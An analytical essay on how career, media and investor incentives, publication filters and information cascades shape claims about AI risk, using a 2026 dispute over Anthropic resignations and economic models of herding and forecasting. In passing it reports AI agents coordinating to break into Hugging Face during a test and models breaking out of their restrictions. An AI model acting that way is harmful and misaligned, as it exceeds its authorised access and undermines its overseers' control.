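# How incentives shape the production and spread of claims about AI risk

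## The question and the competing explanations

Public warnings and reassurances about artificial intelligence (AI) come from researchers, executives, journalists and investors, most of whom gain or lose something by what they say. In September 2026, a public dispute broke out over how much these incentives explain their claims. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a similar warning. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*),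 and critics linked the warnings to the planned share sales. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling the world that their work deserves unprecedented investment. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* defended the staff's sincerity by pointing to company leaders who gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

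The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, quotes Coxon's insistence that his warning "is not a marketing stunt" and answers that a statement can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". The speakers' sincerity therefore does not settle much. A sincere person can hold a belief for bad reasons, and a sincere warning can spread widely because other people benefit from repeating it. An *incentive explanation* is the view that a claim is common because people gain something by making or spreading it, and it can be correct even if every speaker is honest.

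### What counts as a claim, and who carries it

An *AI risk claim* is a public statement that AI will or will not cause serious harm, including statements of how likely or how soon. The definition includes denials because reassurance can benefit the speaker as much as alarm does. Some of these claims, such as Hubinger's 10 percent figure, concern *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others concern lesser harms, as when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in January 2026 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* counts this forecast among the industry's sales pitches.

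*AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing most human work. Mustafa Suleyman, formerly head of consumer AI at Microsoft, gave a short timeline when he said AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. A timeline need not mention harm, but it strongly affects how urgent a warning sounds.

Claims about AI risk are easier to assess when it is clear which system they are about. Shortly after giving his 10 percent figure, Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). He fears superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which he thinks could arise once AI systems start building better AI systems. Anyone quoting the exchange could therefore choose either his alarming claim or his reassuring one.

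That choice is part of *amplification*, which means repeating, reporting or promoting a claim. *Production* is making the claim in the first place. Similar claims can be amplified to very different degrees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical, although Leike wrote about a neglected safety culture rather than extinction. The substance of Coxon's post was not new either. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces it back at least to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Coxon's reasons for writing might explain why the post exists, but they cannot explain why it reached so many more people than earlier warnings did. Explaining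 that requires looking at the people who passed it on and the audience they had.

### Three rewards, each pulling in two directions

Researchers can have career incentives either to speak out about AI risk or to stay silent. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that employees who speak out against an AI company can expect big podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. But when Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, which could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten. Any colleague leaving on similar terms had a strong reason to say nothing. The same post notes that Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning (the technique behind current AI), runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

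Journalists need sources who will talk and readers who will click, and an alarmed insider supplies both. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had an interview with Coxon within about two days of his resignation, and reported that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested (became his to keep). In *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, a columnist for the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS admits that the media, himself included, fall for the doomsday pitch every time. But a reporter who depends on a company for early looks at its products has a reason to keep coverage friendly. Scepticism also attracts readers. The subscription outlet Zeteo ran a warning by the AI researcher Nate Soares one day and a rebuttal the next, with an invitation to subscribe above the rebuttal. In the rebuttal, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) complains that stories of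 rogue AI "generate press and impress investors", though the rebuttal is also press coverage.

Alarm about AI could be good news for investors if it increases spending on AI. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that if AI models really are dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, described a way alarm could hurt investors instead. He said doom talk could lead the White House to take a stake in a company and dilute the other shareholders.

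We cannot tell from the two companies' share offerings which effect is larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that listing in 2026 would be inadvisable and gave AI safety as the main reason. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) attributes the delay to Coxon's post, but acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned to wait anyway. Nolan had reported in the first days of the dispute that the timetable was already slipping towards 2027. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alarm did not stop that offering from succeeding, but one sale is not enough to show whether it raised or lowered the price.

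### Four ways a reward can act

The crudest explanation is **deliberate exaggeration**, where people knowingly overstate or understate the risk. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes this charge in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writing that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, and that companies training large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily. Astral Codex Ten sorts such accusations into three kinds: companies talk up danger to make the product sound powerful, to draw attention away from harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to win rules that only a few large firms can satisfy. All of these accusations assume that speakers say something different from what they believe. The same would be true of an executive who privately worried about the risks but played them down in public.

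**Sincere but motivated belief** leaves no such gap, because the reward changes the belief itself. Ng says he has watched people begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist over time, then keep going because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier statements. That is one man's observation of people he disagrees with, but the mechanism is familiar and not confined to alarm. Coxon described a version of it to Mills, saying that inside the companies there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or about China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. It is convenient for someone who wants to keep building to believe that rivals are reckless, and for someone whose savings are in the company to believe that the product is harmless.

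A reward can also work by **selecting who is hired or heard**, without changing anyone's mind. Employers pick applicants who share their outlook, and producers book guests who will hold an audience. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington quoted in Prospect, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says industry insiders get a credulous hearing whether they are enthusiasts or doomsayers, while journalists ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Selection could explain this pattern if Anthropic promotes people who take its mission seriously, or if its earliest recruits joined because they were already worried and have since risen. The pattern would also fit if senior people see more of the evidence.

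The remaining explanation is **selection of which true findings to publicise**. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a discussion among TechCrunch editors for Chinese readers. In it, Kirsten Korosec suggested that when AI companies disclose models breaking their restrictions, they may be showing off capability without intending to. Her colleague Sean O'Kane objected that the recent incidents looked to him like companies that had not fully mastered their own models, not like polished promotion. They can both be right, since a company can have a real, unplanned accident and still choose how prominently to announce it. The Straits Times takes a similar view of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. It calls the evidence "unsettling" and says Anthropic presented it with a slick video.

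Reassuring claims also depend on which part of a finding is emphasized. Nolan reports that executives at both companies said more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. The rest of that finding is less reassuring, because the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does stray.

### Explanations that need no reward

People can also arrive at similar views without anyone arranging or paying for it, which is called *uncoordinated belief formation*.

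People may copy one another. This is often reasonable, as when someone trusts an expert's view without checking the reasons (*deference*). Copying can also lead to more copying. In an *information cascade*, people sensibly set aside their own evidence and copy those who acted before them. In an *availability cascade*, repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so people repeat it more. Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where on earth the insiders' probabilities come from, and describes a small, strange community whose members trade personal estimates of doom. Such a group seems a good place to look for copying, though this is an outside impression, not a measurement. The article also cautions critics against dismissing the warnings by reflex.

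Many researchers may also have become more worried at the same time because they learned the same facts. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated to break into Hugging Face, an AI company, while pursuing a goal in a test. Marks pointed to break-ins of this sort when he explained his concern.

People at AI companies who worry about AI risk may also have held that worry before they joined. Astral Codex Ten reports that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, years before Anthropic existed, and Jacobin agrees that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. On this explanation, worried people founded the companies and others who shared their worry joined them. This would be a *selection effect*, a pattern that comes from who joins a group rather than from anyone changing their mind.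 From the outside it looks the same as the hiring effect described above, since both produce a worried staff, but here people choose a workplace that suits their beliefs, rather than an employer choosing people whose beliefs suit its interests.

Early warnings about AI are good evidence against the claim that executives invented the danger to sell a product, but much weaker evidence against incentive explanations in general. Many people had opinions about AI in 2013, and those with a large audience today may be the ones whose opinions turned out to be good for raising money.

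More than one explanation can apply to the same episode. For example, a researcher who has feared AI since her student days might join a laboratory because of that fear, see an alarming test result and speak publicly about it. A newspaper might then run the story to attract readers, who share it because their friends did, while an analyst tells clients to expect more spending on security. Prior belief, evidence, an audience reward, copying and an investor's interest would all have played a part, and the influence of incentives would differ at each step.

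### Why a motive does not refute a claim, and why it still counts

Suppose this researcher's shares would double in value if the public came to fear extinction. Her stake would not change the chance of extinction. Judging a claim false because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, whether the critic points to LeCun's company or to Anthropic's share offering. Several participants in the debate acknowledge this. Big Technology says speaking out is good marketing for whistleblowers but adds that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings". Ng, after listing many motives for fearmongering, concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and says he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

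Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030. He also defends Coxon against false stories about his career, and separates what Coxon can report (how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think) from what is speculation or outside his expertise.

Motive matters when the listener has to take somebody's word. A warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. In terms of odds:

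odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

In an invented example, an expert with nothing at stake would warn the public 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by four, so a listener who began at 10 percent should move to about 31 percent. If a reward for warning raised those figures to 90 and 60 percent, the multiplier would drop to 1.5 and the listener should reach only about 14 percent. If she would warn no matter what, the listener should stay at 10 percent. Her warning should lower the listener's estimate only if the reward made her likelier to warn when there was no danger than when there was. A motive can therefore weaken or even eliminate a claim's value as evidence without being evidence for the opposite. The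 same arithmetic applies to reassurance and to silence. If companies penalize speaking, the absence of warnings from their former staff is weak evidence of safety.

A *costly signal*, by contrast, is a statement that is more believable because the speaker gives something up to make it. The obvious candidate is Coxon, who gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. That was a real financial sacrifice, but he kept his OpenAI equity and pledged its value to AI safety organisations only in November, after public ridicule, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. A sacrifice is evidence that the speaker believes a claim, but it is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, and it cannot turn a personal hunch about extinction into a measured probability.

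The speaker's motives are no reason to discount an argument that listeners can follow themselves or an incident that outsiders have confirmed. The one exception is when companies choose which incidents to publicise. Every report may then be accurate and the collection may still mislead, because twenty alarming tests are little help in estimating how often models misbehave unless somebody also counts the tests in which nothing happened.

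## Models of how rewards change what gets said

The odds calculation that applied to a warning from an interested expert works for any claim a speaker gains by making. In the usual notation:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(claim | true) / P(claim | false)

"Prior" and "posterior" mean before and after hearing the claim. P(claim | true) is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*.

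### Rewarded warnings, costly warnings and paid reassurance

In an invented example, a listener puts the chance of some AI disaster at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A researcher would warn of the disaster with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her warning raises the odds to 3 to 9 and the probability to 25 percent. Then warnings start to bring grants and television invitations, and the probability that she would warn even if there were no danger rises to 0.8. The ratio drops to 1.125, so her warning should now raise the listener's probability only to about 11 percent.

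Her silence also becomes less informative. Before the reward, it should have lowered the listener's estimate from 10 percent to under 2 percent. Afterwards, it should lower the estimate only to about 5 percent.

A warning is stronger evidence when giving it would harm the speaker. If speaking out would end her career at the company, she might do it with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.03 if it were not. Her warning is then 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate of that danger from 10 percent to about 53 percent. But most people in her position would stay quiet even if the danger were real, so her silence should lower the estimate only to about 7 percent.

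The penalty helps here only because it deters false warnings more than true ones. If it had cut both original probabilities by two thirds, to 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio would still be 3 and the listener's estimate would still be 25 percent. Forfeited shares, as in Coxon's case, are therefore better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy, because sincere people lose the same amount whether they are right or wrong. The forfeit also costs the speaker little if they expect book deals or a new job to make up the loss.

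If an executive would call a system safe with probability 0.9 when it is safe and 0.3 when it is dangerous, hearing him say so should lower a listener's estimate of danger from 10 percent to about 3.6 percent. If his shares depend on public confidence and he would call even a dangerous system safe with probability 0.8, the estimate should fall only to about 9 percent. A company could also back its reassurance with money by accepting unlimited liability for any harm its system causes. If it would do so with probability 0.3 for a safe system and 0.03 for a dangerous one, accepting liability should lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Liability is arguably a better signal than a forfeited salary because the company pays only if it turns out to be wrong. It stops working for the largest harms, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate anyone and nobody would be left to collect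 damages after human extinction.

This assumes that the listener knows the two probabilities, but in practice she has to guess them. If she thinks the researcher is as likely as not to be rewarded for warning, the probability of a false warning averages 0.55, and her estimate should end at about 15 percent. The ratios also multiply only if the speakers are independent. Three independent warnings with a ratio of 3 would take her from 10 percent to 75 percent, but if the later speakers only repeated the first, she should stay at 25 percent however many there were. Three independent warnings from rewarded speakers would take her to about 14 percent.

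AI risk adds its own difficulty, because many claims about it are probabilities. Ten years without a catastrophe would not prove Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent wrong. In practice, a reader can apply the calculation by asking whether the speaker would have given the same figure if her evidence had pointed to 1 percent.

### Honest researchers and selected results

Rewards can also distort a whole field without anyone in it responding to them. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) compare research methods to giraffes' necks, which grew longer because long-necked giraffes left more offspring, not because any giraffe stretched. They argue that methods evolve in the same way if they vary between laboratories, the variation affects who succeeds, and students pick up habits from their supervisors or from successful people elsewhere. If jobs go to the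 people who publish most, habits that lead to publication will spread, including those that produce false results.

Smaldino and McElreath support this with a simulation of competing laboratories whose researchers "have the utmost integrity" and never cheat. Other laboratories copy the methods of productive ones, whose students are also more likely to start laboratories of their own. This selection for high output led to worse methods and a growing share of false discoveries. Replication (other laboratories repeating published studies) slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

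Smaldino and McElreath's main real-world example is *statistical power*, the probability that a study detects a real effect. Small studies have low power, but they are cheap and researchers can run many of them. Suppose a field tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, and each false idea has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. With 80 percent power, the field makes an average of 8 true discoveries and 4.5 false ones, so about 36 percent of its discoveries are wrong. With 20 percent power, it makes only 2 true discoveries and the same number of false ones, so about 69 percent are wrong. The psychologist Jacob Cohen complained about low power in a widely cited 1962 paper. Smaldino and McElreath combined reviews covering about 60 years of behavioural research and found that power had not improved.

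The model's conditions seem plausible for research on AI risk, since students learn from supervisors and a striking result helps a career. But the field is young and selection through students takes time, though copying successful people elsewhere is faster. AI companies may also hire people for reasons other than their publication count. The model does not predict the direction of the errors, either. In AI safety research, a "positive result" might be a finding that an AI system deceives its testers or that a safeguard works. Rewarding publishable results could inflate both kinds of finding, so the model alone can't explain an excess of alarm.

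The direction of the distortion depends on which findings get through. Imagine 100 sound studies of whether AI models misbehave in some way. Ten find alarming behaviour and 90 find nothing, and all 100 are correct. Journals publish 80 percent of the alarming results and 20 percent of the null ones. Readers then see 8 alarming papers and 18 null papers, so about 31 percent of the published studies are alarming, although only 10 percent of all studies were. The general rule has the same form as the odds formula:

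published odds of alarm = true odds of alarm × (publication rate for alarming results ÷ publication rate for null results)

Here the publication rates differ by a factor of 4, so a reader who knew the rates could divide by 4 to recover the true figure. Without the rates, she can't correct for the filter by reading more papers, because every paper has passed through it.

The effects of successive filters also compound. If newspapers covered half of the 8 alarming papers and 5 percent of the null ones, about 82 percent of the studies in the news would be alarming. A company that preferred good news could produce the opposite pattern from the same 100 studies. If it released 20 percent of the alarming results and 80 percent of the null ones, the public would see 2 alarming results among 74, or less than 3 percent.

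The assumption that results come in two kinds, and that everyone agrees which is which, is doubtful. If a company's model breaks out of its restrictions in a test, the company may present the result as a warning, a proof of capability or a success for its testing team.

### Agreeing with the crowd, and standing out from it

Researchers may also adjust what they say to what others have already said. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations can rationally copy one another's investments and ignore good information of their own. In this *reputational herding*, people agree with others because being wrong alone would damage their reputations more than being wrong together.

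In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private hint about whether the investment will pay. Some managers are smart and get informative hints, others are dumb and get noise, and none knows which kind he is. Employers watch the decisions and the outcome, then revise their opinion of each manager. Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to receive the same hint, even when it is misleading. Two managers who disagree therefore both look more likely to be dumb, which gives the second a reason to go along with the first.

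Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the shared hints are needed only in a special case. Their reasoning applies to an invented example about AI. Half of all experts are good and judge correctly 80 percent of the time. The other half guess, so an average expert is right 65 percent of the time. Everyone initially thinks a new system has a 55 percent chance of being dangerous. The first expert examines it and says it is dangerous. The second gets a reassuring result, which cancels the first expert's finding and returns her estimate to 55 percent.

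Suppose employers take her verdict at face value and later learn the truth. They raise their estimate that she is good from 50 percent to about 62 percent if she was right, and cut it to about 29 percent if she was wrong. Reporting her reassuring result gives her an expected reputation of about 43 percent, because she still thinks the system is probably dangerous. Echoing the warning gives her about 47 percent, so she echoes it, and her reassuring result never becomes public. If the starting view had been 45 percent and the first expert had said "safe", she would have suppressed an alarming result for the same reason.

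An expert with no career at stake who had to answer yes or no would also have said "dangerous", because 55 percent is more likely than not. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that in simple cases like this one, herding for reputation can have the same outcome as copying for information, as in an information cascade, though the incentives are completely different. People may also act alike because they face similar problems with similar information, which Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) call "spurious herding" in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. They conclude that data on trades and prices can't reliably separate the causes without richer data, especially on what people privately expected. The same is presumably true of public statements about AI.

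The model depends on experts giving coarse answers. If the second expert had said "55 percent, and my own test was reassuring", she would have disclosed everything she knew. Many people who talk about AI risk give percentages, which should make this kind of herding less severe, although a headline may still reduce a percentage to a yes or a no.

Reputation can also push people away from the crowd. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) worked out when forecasters shade their estimates towards the shared view and when they exaggerate their differences from it. Their model suits AI timelines because each forecaster gives a number. If the shared view is that AI will do most human work in 20 years, and one forecaster has equally precise private evidence pointing to 10, her honest estimate is 15 years, halfway between the two.

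Suppose a forecaster wants to look well informed, and her audience assumes that forecasts are honest. The shared view is 20 and her private evidence points to 10. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast would be 15. From that forecast, the audience would infer that her evidence pointed to 10. But she expects the truth to be around 15, so she would rather they thought her evidence pointed to 15. An honest person with that evidence would forecast 17.5, so she does too. In general, if her evidence has precision τ and the shared view has precision ν, an honest forecast gives her evidence a weight of τ/(τ+ν), and her actual forecast gives it the square of that weight. In this case the weight falls from a half to a quarter.

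In a contest where the closest forecast wins, she does the opposite and shifts her forecast away from the shared view. Most of her rivals are clustered near that view, so she would split the prize with many of them if the truth is there. Moving a little further out than her honest estimate barely reduces her chance of being right but noticeably reduces the number of people she would share with. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, where each forecaster responds correctly to the others, the weight on private evidence is (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν. With equal precision, the weight is about 0.62, and she forecasts 13.8 years.

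| What the forecaster gains from | What she does | Her forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A small error, under a scoring rule fixed in advance | Reports honestly | 15 years |
| Looking well informed to people who take forecasts at face value | Shades towards the shared view | 17.5 years |
| Looking well informed to people who expect strategic forecasts | Gives a vaguer answer | "Sooner than most think" |
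| Being closest in a large winner-take-all contest | Exaggerates her difference | 13.8 years |

The third row is the outcome if the audience understands the game. Shading then stops working, and forecasts become imprecise instead of biased.

All the reputational cases assume that the forecaster knows no more about her own talent than the audience does. If she knows she is talented, she has a reason to exaggerate, because talented people's honest estimates tend to be further from the shared view, so an estimate far from it makes her look talented.

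Evidence from finance fits parts of both models. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which unusually high forecasts also tended to be too high, as the contest model predicts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older stock analysts departed further from the consensus than younger ones. That could be because younger analysts have more to lose, or because older ones know their own ability better. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, confirmed some of the reputational model's predictions in the laboratory but also saw behaviour that the standard theory doesn't predict.

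When these models are applied to AI risk, their weakest assumption is that everybody eventually sees the outcome. This is reasonable for a forecast about next year's test scores but fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to reward a forecaster who had predicted it correctly. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that an earlier model by Prendergast and Stole, in which the audience never sees the outcome, produces exaggeration. If these models apply at all, I'd expect confident experts to exaggerate most about the claims that are hardest to check. Experts known for scepticism would have the same reason to exaggerate their doubts.

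The basic 2006 model also leaves out forecasters who profit from what listeners do with the forecast, so it doesn't cover anyone with shares in an AI company. It assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, whereas many people who warn about AI hope the warning will prevent what it predicts. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, put reputation, contests and bias into one framework, which better fits an AI researcher who has a reputation, an audience and shares.

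### Readers who want agreement, and firms that want rules

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model readers who dislike slanted reporting but like to see their beliefs confirmed. In the model, a newspaper earns the most by compromising between the evidence and what its readers already believe. If the evidence supports a 5 percent risk, readers believe the risk is 25 percent, and they dislike slant and contradiction equally, the most profitable figure to report is 15 percent. If readers instead believe the risk is 1 percent, the most profitable figure is 3 percent.

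In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, adding a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't remove the slant if all readers share a belief, because both papers cater to the same taste. If readers disagree, the papers divide the market and slant in opposite directions. Each reader then gets a distorted picture, although someone who read all the papers could work out a fairly accurate one. On this model, alarming and dismissive coverage of AI can be profitable at the same time.

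I'm not sure how many readers have a firm enough opinion about AI risk for this model to work. Someone who has never thought about AI takeover has no opinion to confirm, and may click on a frightening story because it is new. Zeteo also fits the model poorly, since it published a warning and a rebuttal on consecutive days instead of picking one side. The model also leaves out sources, so it cannot represent a reporter who softens a story to keep access to a company.

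Businesses can help spread a claim without making it themselves. The economist Bruce Yandle described how in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title refers to laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers had a financial reason to help, because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other.

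The AI version critics usually have in mind is a licensing rule. Suppose a safety licence costs every AI developer $20 million a year and drives out small rivals whose customers are worth $100 million a year to the largest company. That company gains $80 million a year whether or not AI is dangerous, so it would support the rule either way. Its support therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. The sincere campaigners' arguments for the rule keep the weight they had before the company joined in. If a company instead supported a rule that would cost it $80 million, its support would be a costly signal.

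Campaigns against AI regulation have bootleggers too. A campaigner may sincerely believe that faster AI development will cure diseases, and a company that wants to avoid the cost of safety testing can support the same campaign.

To apply Yandle's story, we need to tell the two groups apart and know who gains from a rule. Neither is easy in AI. A company whose founders feared AI before they had anything to sell may contain both groups, sometimes in the same person. A rule's effect on profits also depends on details such as the size of company it covers. For example, a licence requirement that exempts small developers could cost the largest company money. The story is therefore most useful when applied to a specific draft of a rule, because "AI regulation" in general is too vague.

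### A simulation with all the actors in it

The models above each cover one or two actors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simulation in which most of these actors react to one another. The simulation is about benchmarks (standard tests used to score AI models), but it includes a news outlet and investors who respond to the news.

The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes scores, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product. The evaluator then scores their models, incidents occur at random, the outlet publishes, and consumers, the regulator and funders respond in that order. Large language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders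 in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others. The outlet follows fixed rules in every run.

A critical incident always gets a headline. Other events compete for six slots a round, which the program fills by a weighted draw that favours major and moderate incidents. These events include large jumps in score, a new leader on the scoreboard and a test on which models have stopped improving. Another trigger is an incident that follows three rounds in which the developer with the best scores was not the one with the most customers. Minor incidents, which make up half of all incidents, do not trigger coverage. The rules therefore act as a publication filter, like the one in the earlier example. Even if every major and moderate incident got a headline, critical incidents would make up 14 percent of reported incidents but only 7 percent of all incidents.

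The outlet also produces a tone score for its coverage, from −1 to 1, and an overall mood of optimism, scepticism or crisis. The mood worsens as moderate and more serious incidents accumulate, and recovers after a quiet period. Bad coverage makes more of a developer's customers consider alternatives. Venture capital and corporate funders multiply their rating of a developer by 1 + 0.5 × tone, so the worst coverage halves the rating and the best raises it by half. In the runs with fixed rules, a mood of crisis makes each developer try to move four percentage points of its budget from research to safety.

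The simulation therefore assumes that alarm is bad for AI investment. Critics of AI "doom marketing" propose that investors take warnings of danger as a sign that the technology is powerful, but the simulation leaves this possibility out. Nobody in the simulation earns money or status from a warning. The outlet has no readers to please, no revenue and no sources to protect.

Dave and colleagues' main experiment compared public benchmarks with ones that keep their questions and scoring weights private. They ran each condition 50 times with fixed rules and 10 times with language models. In the language-model runs, keeping the questions and weights private shrank the gap between a model's score and how well it served users on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. They also made a small comparison of what happens when an evaluator sells extra test attempts to the developers it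 scores. They proposed studies of disclosure laws and of audits that check safety promises, but did not run them. They only outlined studies of benchmark sponsorship and media coverage, so they did not test the effect of the media either.

In one reported run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in the round after a critical incident. The run can't show how much of that loss came from bad press, because the incident also lowered customers' satisfaction directly and the researchers did not repeat the run with the media outlet switched off. They call the simulation a hypothesis generator and say that it does not predict any real market. To study incentives to make claims about AI risk, the simulation would need readers for the outlet, insiders who can choose whether to speak, and funders who can respond to alarm by giving more money or less.

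## Models of how beliefs converge without coordination

People can come to agree about AI even if none of them gains by agreeing. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out when an information cascade will form among people who want only to be right. One of their examples is a paper that two journals have already rejected. A referee at a third journal who hears about the rejections has good reason to judge the paper less favorably, even though the second referee may have relied on the first referee's judgment.

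### How copying starts

Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. People examine it one at a time. Each gets a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, then announces "dangerous" or "safe". Everyone hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the two possibilities equally likely goes with her own evidence.

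The first person follows her evidence, so others can infer it from her verdict. If she says "dangerous", the odds of danger are 2 to 1. If the second person's evidence also points to danger, the odds double to 4 to 1 and he agrees with her. If his evidence points to safety, it cancels hers and leaves the odds even, so he goes with his own evidence and says "safe". His verdict matches his evidence in both cases, so others can infer his evidence too.

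Now suppose the first two people have both said "dangerous". The third person starts from odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, before she looks at any evidence herself. Reassuring evidence would halve the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours danger, so she says "dangerous" whatever she finds. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same odds and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him.

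If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels and the third person is in the same position as the first. When one verdict leads by one, a person's contrary evidence can still bring the odds level, so people keep using their own evidence. Once the lead reaches two, it outweighs any one person's contrary evidence, and people start copying the leading verdict.

To find out how often the crowd gets it wrong, take the speakers in pairs. Both have correct evidence with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both have misleading evidence with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they split and the next pair starts afresh. A correct cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, and the crowd settles on the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the general formula is:

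chance that the crowd settles on the right answer = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Adding more people does not make the group more reliable, because the copying begins early. On average, only 3.6 people speak from their own evidence before it starts, and the chance that it has begun by the time ten have spoken is 98 percent. A cascade of thousands is about as reliable as a secret ballot of five people, which would be wrong 21 percent of the time. If people published their evidence instead of their verdicts, a majority count would be wrong about 12 percent of the time with 11 people and about 0.03 percent of the time with 101.

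The 20 percent error rate depends on what people do when their evidence is evenly balanced. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, so the second person's verdict is a less reliable sign of that person's own evidence, and the error rate rises to about 29 percent. This is only slightly lower than the 33 percent error rate of one person working alone.

The order of speakers can matter more than the evidence. If four people examine the system, and two hold alarming evidence while two hold equally strong reassuring evidence, the evidence as a whole favours neither answer. Yet everyone will say "dangerous" if the two with alarming evidence speak first, and "safe" if the other two do.

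### Why a small piece of news can end it

Once copying starts, belief in the danger stays at 80 percent however many people join in. Suppose a public test then points to safety, and the test is no more reliable than one person's private evidence. The odds of danger fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose own evidence is reassuring now finds danger and safety equally likely, so she says "safe", and verdicts start to carry information again. The test would have the same effect even if a million people had joined the consensus.

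Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent, which gets harder to break as more people join. They also calculate how much occasional public findings help when each person's private evidence is right 75 percent of the time and undecided people toss a coin. Without public findings, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with an average of one finding per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

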